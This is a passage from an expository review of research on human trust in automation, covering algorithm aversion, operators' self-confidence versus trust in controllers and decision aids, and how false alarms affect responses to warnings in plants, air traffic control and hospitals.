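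Gao and Lee compared the model with records of 24 people who ran the later version of the plant in four-minute trials. It accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variation in how much these people used automatic control. Gao and Lee chose some of the constants by searching for a good fit, which makes the match weaker evidence for the model. Setting s to 1 removes the separate inertia of trust, yet in one condition the fit was still 77 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when s was 0.5. The records are therefore little help in judging how slowly trust itself changes.

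Those records also provide no test of the model's explanation of why a controller stays off, because every trial began with the automation running, which gave the operators a fresh chance to see how it performed. The evidence on that point comes from comparing experiments. Trust in the pump controller did not fully recover, but in two other studies people went back to using automation as soon as the automation had recovered. Gao and Lee suggest that the type of automation may be one reason for the difference. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways.

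People may also be slow to return to automation for a simpler reason. Victor Riley, whom Raeth and Reising quote, pointed out that when pilots can do a task themselves and use automation mainly to save work, its failure matters more to them than its recovery. They would therefore turn it off quickly but be slow to turn it back on.

The loop should be weaker for alarms and decision aids. A doctor who has stopped following a program's advice still sees it and can notice when it turns out to be right, but only if the doctor learns the outcome, which some overrides prevent. A doctor who closes the advice window without reading it can't check the advice against the outcome, much like an operator who has switched a controller off.

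### Why some errors cost more trust than others

The size of an error is a poor predictor of how much trust people will lose. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. If a pump always delivers 10 per cent too little, the operator can easily compensate by asking for 11 per cent more. If its error keeps changing, the operator has to watch it all the time. Lee and See also note that a system's worst behaviour tends to shape trust in it, so an average error rate may not reflect what operators remember.

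Errors on easy cases are especially damaging to trust. Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson showed this in 2006 with people who used an automated aid to search for targets. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. People whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, so their overall performance was worse. In a second experiment, false alarms on easy trials had much the same effect as misses.

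An automated aid's mistake on an easy case gives little information about how well it handles difficult ones. Software that overlooks a soldier standing in the open, because of a strange shadow, may still be better than people at finding soldiers under camouflage. People naturally infer that an aid that misses an obvious target will also miss a hidden one. That inference would usually be sound for a human colleague, who finds the same targets hard as everyone else, but it is weaker for a machine. To judge the software, an operator needs its record on difficult cases.

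People also expect more from machines than from other people. In Dzindolet and colleagues' 2002 experiments on detecting camouflaged soldiers, participants predicted that an automated aid would make about 14 errors in 200 photographs and a human aid about 46. If each then made 25, the machine would have made almost twice as many errors as people expected, and the human only about half as many.

Lee and See report that participants said they preferred automated aids, but were more likely to under-rely on them than on human aids. Dzindolet and colleagues attributed this to an expectation that machines should perform almost perfectly. If so, a confident sales pitch could cause people to lose more trust after the first mistake.

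### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how seeing an algorithm's forecasts affects people's willingness to use it. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They predicted how well real students had done, as a percentile among their classmates, from information such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. They could also use a statistical model built from the same data.

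One group first saw the model make 15 predictions and learned how the students had actually done. A second group made 15 predictions of their own and learned the results. A third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result. The model's average error on those students was 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants, and its forecasts would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38.

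People who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it. The published test statistics imply that the share choosing the model was roughly 40 percentage points lower among people who had seen both its forecasts and their own than among those who had never seen its forecasts. The difference remained when Dietvorst and colleagues counted only the people who had seen the model outperform them. Seeing their own errors had no such effect.

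A larger study asked 1,036 people online to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. The model was typically wrong by about four places and the participants by about eight. Here the same comparison implies a difference of only about 15 points. The model's clearer advantage may have reduced the aversion, although the task, payment and participants also differed. In another study, people had to choose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Those who had seen the model perform were still less willing to choose it, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

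These studies also show how unrealistic people's expectations can be. Airline forecasters who had seen neither set of forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to place 17 themselves. At the accuracy the study measured, the model would get 6 right and a person 2. After seeing both perform, people roughly halved their estimates to about 16 and 9, so they still expected the model to get nearly twice as many right. Yet when they rated their confidence in general, their ratings fell only for the model.

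Disappointed hopes of perfection explain only part of the loss of trust. Among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63 per cent chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55 per cent if they had. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Some people may have chosen the human because they disliked depending on a model they had seen fail, not because they misjudged which was more accurate.

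In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported what looks like the opposite result, which they called algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph, received a number as advice and could then revise their estimate. The number was the same for everyone, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, the first group moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice and the second group moved 30 per cent.

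The two findings are more compatible than their names suggest. Logg's participants received no feedback, so they never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in themselves. In addition, Logg's participants could move part of the way towards the advice, while Dietvorst's had to hand over all ten forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) examines how letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts changes that choice.

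People may discount an algorithm's advice even when they have not seen it err. Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is the choice an operator usually faces. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

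Later experiments support this account. Benedikt Berger and colleagues (2021) found no difference in how much people relied on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but once people had seen both err, they relied less on the algorithm than on the human. The difference disappeared when the adviser visibly improved with experience. In a 2025 analysis of 163 studies, Xin Qin and colleagues found that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human and do not think the task calls for personal treatment. Otherwise they tend to prefer the human.

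A new factory controller would often meet both of Qin's conditions, so its operators may well be willing to use it at first. An aid that advises on individual patients may face resistance before it has made a mistake. People can also under-rely on a system without seeing it make an error. The used-car buyers Mishra and colleagues studied in 2026 received no feedback but still rejected a good deal of correct advice. Some of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also refused the model even though they had not seen it fail.

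### How a loss of trust appears in usage records

If a failure caused the disuse, the records should show normal use beforehand, a drop after a failure that operators could see, and low use that continues after the repair. Low use should count as disuse only once the automation again performs better than the operators. Someone needs to confirm this by testing the automation, because the fault may remain even when an engineer has recorded the repair as finished.

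A team's average use of automation can hide how individual operators respond to a failure. People in Gao and Lee's data usually spent either all or none of a trial under automatic control. If a team's use falls from 100 to 60 per cent after a failure, every operator may be using the controller less, or four in ten may have stopped using it. Only those who had stopped would learn nothing from the controller's recovery, so use needs to be recorded for each operator.

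Comparisons within the plant can strengthen the case. Since distrust in the experiments stayed with the faulty controller, operators will probably keep using its neighbours. Those who were on shift during the failure will probably avoid the faulty controller more than those who were not, although Lee and See's review suggests that gossip can also change people's trust in a system they have not used. With a decision aid, investigators can compare how often people followed correct advice before the failure and after the repair.

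If use returns within a few trials after a failure, operators can probably see that the automation is working again, and their trust is recovering. If use stays near zero for months, they may have no way to find out that it works. But if use was already low before the failure, or fell when nothing had visibly gone wrong, the low use probably has another cause.

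## Self-confidence and the decision to take over

Operators who trust a controller may still switch it off if they think they can do better by hand. In a 1994 paper, John Lee and Neville Moray tested whether operators tend to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when it does not. If so, a controller that has never failed can go unused because its operators overrate their own skill.

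### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray again used their simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators could switch each of three subsystems between manual and automatic control at any time. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes how participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days while one subsystem failed periodically. At the end of each session, they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the work by hand.

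Lee and Moray then modelled how much each operator used automatic control. In outline, the model reads:

use(n) = h × use(n − 1) + k × [trust(n) − self-confidence(n)] + bias + random variation

Here n is the trial number, h represents habit, and k represents how strongly operators respond to the gap between trust and self-confidence. The bias is a separate constant for each person, since some people lean towards manual control and others towards automatic control regardless of their ratings.

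Suppose use is measured as a percentage, h is 0.7 and k is 5. Two operators both rate their trust two points above their self-confidence, but one has no bias and the other has a bias of +10. The first settles at 33 per cent automatic control and the second at 67 per cent. If the second operator's trust then falls to two points below self-confidence, use drops to 47 per cent in the next trial and is still 16 per cent in the fourth trial after the change. People with the same opinions can therefore use a controller very differently, and a change of opinion takes time to show in the records.

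Lee reports that the model accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. It also described operators' behaviour in another experiment with different faults, where their individual biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

These percentages do not show how much trust and self-confidence contributed. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that Lee and Moray's participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control, even after a failure. When people mostly stay in the same mode, their previous use and a personal constant will predict their present use well, even if trust has little influence.

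Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, conclude that operators were biased towards persisting with manual control. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators took over by hand. When faults made manual control difficult, very few turned to the automation, and some kept going by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. Effort cannot explain the difference, because engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than entering a manual command.

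### Why more trust may change nothing

In a hypothetical example, a decision aid is right in 85 out of 100 cases, but its operator believes it is right in 80. Working alone, the operator is right in 75 cases but believes the figure is 85. The table shows the effect of correcting one of these beliefs.

| | Aid's accuracy, as the operator sees it | Own accuracy, as the operator sees it | Operator's choice | Correct decisions per 100 |
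|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 85% | Own judgement | 75 |
| After trust rises | 84% | 85% | Own judgement | 75 |
| After trust becomes fully accurate | 85% | 85% | No reason to prefer either | 75 or 85 |
| After only the self-estimate becomes accurate | 80% | 75% | Aid | 85 |

Raising the operator's trust to 84 per cent removes most of the error in their estimate of the aid, but they still reject it. Even perfectly accurate trust would only lead them to rate the aid and themselves equally. Once their self-estimate is corrected to below 80 per cent, they accept the aid, even though they still underrate it.

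An upgrade may not help either. If the manufacturer raises the aid's accuracy to 89 per cent and the operator's estimate of it also rises by four points, to 84, the operator still decides alone. The operator now makes 14 fewer correct decisions per hundred than the aid would, up from ten fewer before the upgrade.

Dzindolet and colleagues use the term "perceived utility" for the result of an operator's comparison between the aid and themselves. They argue that a more reliable aid will not get more use until people believe it is better than they are. In their view, people get the comparison wrong partly because they expect too much of machines at first and partly because they overrate themselves. An appraisal error is choosing the worse option because of either misjudgement.

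### Choosing oneself over a better aid

The same researchers tested people's choices with 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma. About half showed a soldier in some degree of camouflage. Students saw each photograph for about three quarters of a second, then said whether they had seen a soldier and how confident they were. They then saw the answer of an automated aid, which they knew as a contrast detector.

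At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The researchers then offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, and asked the students whether to count their own decisions or the aid's. Among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81 per cent chose their own.

Members of the group got a similar result in another experiment (Moes and colleagues, 1999), in which 67 per cent of students ignored the aid's decisions after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. But Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found in 2000 that showing people the aid's superior performance reduced disuse. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues published three experiments on perceived utility in 2002, with nearly 275 students in all.

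Overconfidence does not fully explain these choices, because the students had just seen both scores. In one experiment, 23 per cent of participants justified their choice by saying they trusted the aid less than themselves. Some gave reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as feeling that they should earn the reward themselves.

The stakes were also low. If a student had made 60 errors in 200 trials and the aid 30, ten trials would earn the student an average of $3.50 with their own decisions and $4.25 with the aid's. A student who preferred to be paid for their own work would therefore give up only 75 cents of cafeteria credit. The experiments show convincingly that people may not use an aid even after seeing evidence that it performs better, but they are a poor guide to how often professionals would make the same choice when an error could injure someone.

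### Seeing the advice before or after deciding

The same group found what looks like the opposite when people saw the aid's answer before giving their own. In that experiment, the aid was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the participant's group. People erred 27 per cent of the time when the aid was wrong and 13 per cent of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpret this as more misuse than disuse.

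They attribute the result to automation bias, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka's term for treating an automated cue as a substitute for looking for information oneself. A person who sees the word "present" beside a red circle may accept it without thinking hard about the photograph, but one who has already answered has thought about the photograph and can compare the aid's answer with their own.

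The two groups differed in the kind of choice they made as well as in when they saw the advice. The people who saw it first decided separately about each slide, whereas the people who saw it afterwards chose once between two complete sets of answers, so they could not rely on the aid for some slides and on their own judgment for others. A fair test of timing would have given both groups the same kind of choice.

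The error rates also need to be read with care, because they come from a signal detection analysis and are not simple counts. An aid that is 90 per cent accurate is right on 180 of 200 slides. If the error rates applied equally to all three aids, people using this one would make about 23 errors when it was right and 5 when it was wrong. With the 60 per cent aid, they would make about 16 and 22. People were more likely to accept any given wrong answer than to reject any given right one, but with a good aid most of their errors would still have occurred when its answer was right.

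A comparison of two workplaces therefore needs to account for when operators see the advice. A radiologist who reads a scan before opening the software's report may override the software more often than one who sees its marks on the image from the start, even if both think equally well of it.

### Overconfidence and expertise

People who know a subject well have better reason to trust their own judgement, but their confidence may exceed their skill. In 1986 Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen gave people a simple decision rule for making predictions. When the subject was baseball, the experts used the rule less than people with moderate knowledge did. The experts were also more confident, but made fewer correct predictions.

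People who know more about a subject can get worse results if they overestimate their own accuracy and ignore a better rule. Suppose the rule is right 75 per cent of the time. A casual baseball fan who is right 60 per cent of the time thinks the figure is 65, so the fan follows the rule and gets 75 per cent. An enthusiast who is right 68 per cent of the time thinks the figure is 80, so the enthusiast ignores the rule and gets 68 per cent. The professional forecasters who discounted algorithmic advice in Logg and colleagues' research may have made a similar mistake.

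In 2005, Winston Sieck and Arkes studied the link between overconfidence and neglect of a statistical aid more directly. Ordinary feedback did little to reduce overconfidence, but a more demanding form did, and people who received it relied more on the aid. This is better evidence than a comparison of experts with novices, who differ in many ways besides confidence.

Even years of accurate feedback may leave people overconfident. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes a survey of about 3,000 chess players, who have public, official ratings of their playing strength. Players still tended to think they were better than their ratings, especially the lowest-rated players. An operator who rarely learns the outcome of a decision has much less feedback for judging their own ability.

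He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied overconfidence in people given AI advice. For each multiple-choice question in logical reasoning, the 249 participants gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI system that was right about two thirds of the time, and could then change their own. After six questions, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

| Participants' estimate of their own score | Changed to the AI's answer when they disagreed | Final answers correct |
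|---|---|---|
| Too high | 32% | 45% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too low | 50% | 72% |

He et al. conclude that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance. The difference in switching is large, but part of it could result from how they formed the groups. They subtracted each person's actual score from the estimated one, and the actual score already included the effect of the advice. Someone who rejected good advice scored lower and was therefore more likely to count as an overestimator, even if overconfidence had not caused the rejection.

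Other results from the study fit this suspicion. If the overestimators had merely trusted themselves too much, they should at least have kept their correct answers when the AI was wrong. They did so in only 27 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for people with accurate self-estimates, although that difference could be due to chance. A tutorial that explained people's mistakes made the overestimators' self-assessments more accurate, but the rate at which they switched to the AI's answer rose only from 31 to 36 per cent, which could also be due to chance. If people simply compared their trust in the AI with their confidence in themselves, a more accurate self-assessment should have had a larger effect.

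In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to correct people's self-confidence directly, with more encouraging results. People and AI performed better together, and people's reliance on the AI became more rational in some respects. Together with Sieck and Arkes's experiment, this supports the view that overconfidence is a cause of under-reliance, though the size of the effect remains uncertain.

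### Does self-confidence matter more than trust?

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, combined an experiment with a mathematical model to track people's confidence in themselves and in an AI as they had good and bad experiences with its advice. They found that people's self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. If so, an organisation would need to measure only self-confidence.

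They also found that low self-confidence can be dangerous. People often blamed themselves for bad results that were the AI's fault, and got into a vicious circle of relying on an AI that performed badly. Efforts to lower operators' self-confidence could have the same effect if the aid later got worse.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested Lee and Moray's rule with more participants than the early studies. In the first experiment, about 150 students matched the barcodes of packages while watching a truck fill up, and had to dispatch the truck within three seconds of it becoming full. They chose whether to have an alert that worked correctly 86 per cent of the time, once with easy barcodes and once with difficult ones.

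Students who never turned the alert on trusted it less than the others did, but trust did not differ between those who used it once and those who used it both times. Self-confidence fell steadily across the three groups, from those who never used the alert to those who always did. The gap between trust and self-confidence also differed across all three groups. These results fit Lee and Moray's rule and give some support to Chong and colleagues' view that self-confidence matters more than trust.

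However, the students did not follow the rule exactly. Their average self-confidence was about one point higher than their average trust on a ten-point scale, but more than half still chose the alert. Someone who rates both their trust and their self-confidence at six may not consider the automation and themselves equally good, so there is no reason to expect people to switch exactly when the two ratings are equal. The students also gave their ratings after making the choice and may have adjusted them to fit it.

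The link was weaker in Patton's second experiment. Fifty people moved a ship around a screen and tried to identify which of the other ships was hunting or shadowing them. An automated aid raised their accuracy from 26 to 43 per cent. Use of the aid correlated with the gap between trust and self-confidence at only 0.27, just short of statistical significance. That correlation accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in use between people, whereas Lee and Moray's model also included each operator's habits and bias.

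Subtracting one rating from another may hide part of the effect, because the difference contains the random error of both ratings. If each rating has a typical error of one point and the errors are independent, the difference has a typical error of about 1.4 points. For a third experiment, Patton therefore also asked people how strongly they agreed that the automation was better than them at the task, and that they were better than the automation.

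The ship-watchers' accuracy without the aid was almost unrelated to how much they used it, with a correlation of 0.007. The barcode task suggests a reason: people may not notice when they are doing worse, and so see no reason to ask for help. Students matched 93 per cent of the easy packages correctly but only 81 per cent of the difficult ones. They also dispatched fewer trucks on time when the packages were difficult, yet their self-confidence in dispatching trucks barely changed.

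Students who first did the task by hand chose the alert more often than those who started with it, although the two groups did not differ in the gap between trust and self-confidence. Patton suggests that working by hand first makes the benefit of automation easier to see. Letting trainees work manually may therefore be less likely to make them reject automation than the rule implies, at least while the task is new.

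Trust and self-confidence also influence each other. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moves towards the confidence that the AI displays, which affects how accurate their self-confidence is. Telling them immediately whether each decision was right weakened the effect. A system that displays high confidence to win an operator's trust could therefore also raise the operator's self-confidence, leaving the difference between trust and self-confidence much the same. Williams, in *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, models the two as linked, using data from 340 people whose decisions to rely on an autonomous system depended on the combination. Measuring only one of them would miss much of this interaction.

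### Deserved confidence, and too little of either

High self-confidence is a problem only when it is undeserved. Persuading an operator who is right 92 per cent of the time to follow an aid that is right 85 per cent of the time would lead to seven fewer correct decisions in every hundred. The operators in Lee and Moray's study were also right to take manual control when the automatic controllers stopped working.

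An operator's high confidence may also be justified in some cases but not in others. For example, the expert trivia teams that Gor and colleagues studied missed an AI's help far more often when they were confident than when they were unsure. Confidence is a reasonable guide to when to override if the operator's confident answers are more accurate than the aid's. Average scores can't show this, so a reviewer needs both the operator's and the aid's results on the cases where the operator was confident.

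Lee and Moray's rule uses only the difference between the two ratings, so it treats an operator who rates trust at 3 and self-confidence at 4 the same as one who rates them at 8 and 9. Under the rule, both should prefer manual control, but only the second expects to do it well. John Lee, Brian Gore and John Campbell reported in 1999 that low trust combined with low self-confidence raised drivers' workload. A driver who doubts both the car's warnings and their own judgement has to keep checking one against the other.

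In the last of his pasteurisation experiments, Lee found that process operators also monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them, and that certain patterns of monitoring were associated with poor performance. If an operator is right to have a low opinion of both the automation and their own ability, changing those beliefs won't help, and the operator needs training or a better system.

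### Comparing operators' estimates with the record

To find out whether misjudgement is causing a high override rate, an organisation can ask each operator how many of 100 typical cases they would get wrong on their own, and how many the system would get wrong. The two answers are in the same units, unlike ratings of trust and self-confidence. Operators should answer before they see any figures, and preferably in private, since admitting errors in front of a manager may have consequences for them.

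The organisation then compares the answers with the actual error rates. It can calculate the system's error rate from past recommendations if someone has established which were correct. To calculate the operator's, it needs a sample of cases that the operator judged without seeing the advice. Both rates should come from the same cases or from equally difficult ones, because an operator who sees only the hard cases will look worse than a system that handles everything.

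The sample must also be large enough. If an operator's true accuracy is 75 per cent, the result from 100 cases will typically be off by about four percentage points, and the result from 20 cases by about ten. With 20 cases, an operator who claims 85 per cent and scores 75 may have been unlucky. The six questions in He and colleagues' study are enough to show a pattern across many people, but not to judge any one of them.

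| What the comparison shows | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The operator makes more errors than they think, and the system about as many as they think | Overconfidence |
| The system makes fewer errors than the operator thinks, and the operator about as many as they think | Distrust |
| Both estimates are about right, and the operator makes fewer errors | None, as manual control is the better choice |
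| Both estimates are about right, and the system makes fewer errors | Something other than misjudged accuracy, if overriding lowers the operator's results |

An error in an estimate matters only if it reverses the comparison between operator and system. An operator who expects to make 10 errors but makes 15 is overconfident, but this does no harm if the operator knows that the system makes 25. In the earlier example, the operator expects to make 15 errors and the aid to make 20, but the records show 25 for the operator and 15 for the aid. The operator's estimate is off by 10 for their own errors and by 5 for the aid's. Correcting only the estimate of their own errors would lead the operator to expect fewer errors from the aid.

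## False alarms and ignored warnings

Operators may stop responding to a system that works as its designers intended. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and even a detector that rarely errs can give mostly false alarms if the danger is rarer than its errors.

Suppose a monitor inspects 100,000 pumps, of which 1 in 1,000 is about to fail. It raises an alarm for 99 per cent of the failing pumps and 1 per cent of the healthy ones.

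| | About to fail (100 pumps) | Sound (99,900 pumps) | Share about to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Silence | 1 | 98,901 | 0.001% |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, a share of about 9 per cent that engineers call the alarm's positive predictive value. A monitor that detected every failing pump would raise this value only to 9.1 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 50 per cent, and so would using the same monitor on older pumps, 1 in 100 of which is about to fail. A buyer who knows only the detection rate and the false-alarm rate therefore can't tell how often an alarm will be real.

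An alarm that is right 9 per cent of the time is still informative, because a pump that sets it off is 90 times as likely to fail as one picked at random.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, M the loss that responding to a real alarm prevents, and N the cost of responding to a false one. Ignoring the alarm loses p × M on average, and responding loses (1 − p) × N. Responding is the better choice when:

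p > N / (M + N)

If 9 per cent of alarms are genuine, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only when a preventable failure costs more than about ten times as much as a needless shutdown. Suppose shutting down a sound pump costs £1,000 and a preventable failure costs £50,000. Acting on all 1,098 alarms then wastes £999,000, but ignoring them loses £4.95 million. If a failure costs only £5,000, ignoring them loses £495,000 and is the better policy, so operators who disregard the alarm are right and their behaviour isn't disuse.

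Often the operator can also check an alarm before acting, which may be worthwhile even when obeying it outright isn't. If it costs £50 to have a technician find out whether an alarm is real, checking every alarm costs about £55,000. That is far less than the cost of either ignoring them all or shutting down every pump, whichever figure is used for the cost of a failure.

### Compliance and reliance

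*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) found signs that people's trust in a warning system has two parts. Students used a warning indicator to sort items in a simulated production plant. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment.

Meyer also identified reliance, which here has the narrower sense of taking no precautions while the warning is silent. He analysed both compliance and reliance further in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance should depend on how often alarms signal a real hazard, and reliance on how often there is no hazard when the warning is silent.

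*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people treat the two separately. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for system failures, which occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told people which kind of error to expect.

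| Alarm | Sensitivity to failures (d′) | Seconds to respond when an alarm was real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.37 |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 |

False alarms harmed performance more than the same number of misses. People who got frequent false alarms were worse at detecting failures than people with no alarm, and took almost twice as long. They still agreed with 93 per cent of the real alarms and only 35 per cent of the false ones, so they were evidently checking the gauge before they answered. Misses had no detectable effect on how people responded when the alarm sounded.

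False alarms also seemed to make people less willing to rely on the alarm's silence. This group's alarm never missed a failure, so they could have safely ignored the gauge until it sounded. Yet even in trials when the alarm stayed silent, they followed the target less accurately than people with the perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower people's opinion of the whole system.

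But this group's alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. Someone who expects an alarm within seconds may glance at the gauge to prepare for it, while still trusting that no alarm means no problem. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation, although preparing should have made people faster. With about eight people in each group, the experiment is too small to show whether it is right.

The experiment does not show that designers should always prefer misses to false alarms, because it compared equal numbers of each error and measured speed and accuracy rather than harm. A single missed failure may do more harm than all the false alarms that a more sensitive setting would add.

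### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported experiments on the effect of false alarms. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock and measured their fear and what they did to protect themselves. In some experiments, three warnings led up to the shock over three minutes, and people could act at any time before it. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, before the later warnings could inform their decision. Past false alarms could therefore have more influence on the choice.

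Operators who face many alarms can respond to some and ignore others. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were real. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the proportion of real alarms, and the rest responded to all the alarms or to none. Bartlett and McCarley used the same habit, called probability matching, as a comparison for people with decision aids. Bliss's dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on response rates.

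Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove real, is a poor strategy when people can't tell which alarms are real. If 25 per cent are real and both kinds of error are equally bad, ignoring every alarm gives 75 right decisions in 100, while answering a random quarter gives 62.5. If missing a danger is ten times as bad as responding needlessly, answering every alarm is best, and matching does nearly three times as much harm.

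Average response rates can make matching look more common than it is. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. In the first, 56 students decided whether to rework containers that an alarm had flagged, while also doing mental arithmetic. Depending on the group, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the alarms were real.

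The group averages again rose with the proportion of real alarms, but individuals differed from one another. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all. A right decision gained as many points as a wrong one lost, so ignoring the alarms was the best policy when fewer than half were real. It also left more time for the arithmetic.

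Unlike Dixon and colleagues, Manzey and colleagues saw no sign that false alarms made people distrust the system when it gave no alarm. When 86 to 98 per cent of the unflagged containers were safe, everyone left them alone, whether 10 or 50 per cent of the alarms were real.

In a second experiment, 80 students could check each alarm against perfectly reliable data, though each check took about eight seconds away from their arithmetic task. They rarely ignored alarms. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, nobody ignored more than 90 per cent of them, and most people checked almost every one. The checking reduced their arithmetic output to about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in comparable groups of the first experiment. In a third experiment, checking took 14 seconds, and still only three of 60 people ignored more than 80 per cent of the alarms. In the fourth, a heavier workload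 did affect how people responded.

Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, found almost no cry-wolf effect when checking took a single click. Sixty students answered about 97 per cent of alarms, whether the false-alarm rate was 3 or 15 per cent. In every group, though, most alarms were correct, so this was a mild test of the effect.

Together, the experiments suggest that false alarms lead people to ignore an alarm mainly when they can't check it or are too busy to, so their response depends on working conditions as much as on trust.

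### False alarms at work

Air traffic control is a good test of whether false alarms lead people to ignore true ones, because its conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close, are often false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities and classed 47 per cent of the alerts as false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more true alerts that went unanswered or were answered late, or more cases in which aircraft came too close. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

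Wickens and colleagues conclude that there appeared to be no cry-wolf effect. Five facilities are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the result fits the experiments on checking. Controllers are already watching the aircraft on radar, so the alert mostly repeats what they can see. A pilot who gets a collision-avoidance command in the cockpit has much less opportunity to check it.

Other estimates of false alerts are higher. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) classed 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of minimum-altitude warnings in US en-route centres as nuisance alerts. These figures are based partly on how often and when controllers responded, so they can't independently show whether controllers were right to ignore an alert. For *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*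 (2024), experts reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months and found that 313 were false. Controllers have almost no reason to respond to an alarm with that record, and it would be a mistake to call for them to trust it more.

The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore public warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) note in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that 74 per cent of US tornado warnings over five years were false alarms. Much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no cry-wolf effect. But a statistical analysis by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter linked high false-alarm rates in a region to 29–40 per cent more deaths and injuries.

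Trainor and colleagues asked people within a month of an event what they had done after the warning. The false-alarm rate in a person's county predicted whether they had taken shelter or other protective action, but not how many false alarms they thought there had been. If people stop responding because they notice false alarms, their estimates should follow the actual rate. Counties may differ in some other way that affects both warnings and behaviour, or people may learn from false alarms without being able to report how many there were.

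Hospital doctors often override software warnings about prescriptions. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at a large US teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 73 per cent of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers reviewed overrides of these and other kinds of alert, and judged about 60 per cent of those overrides appropriate.

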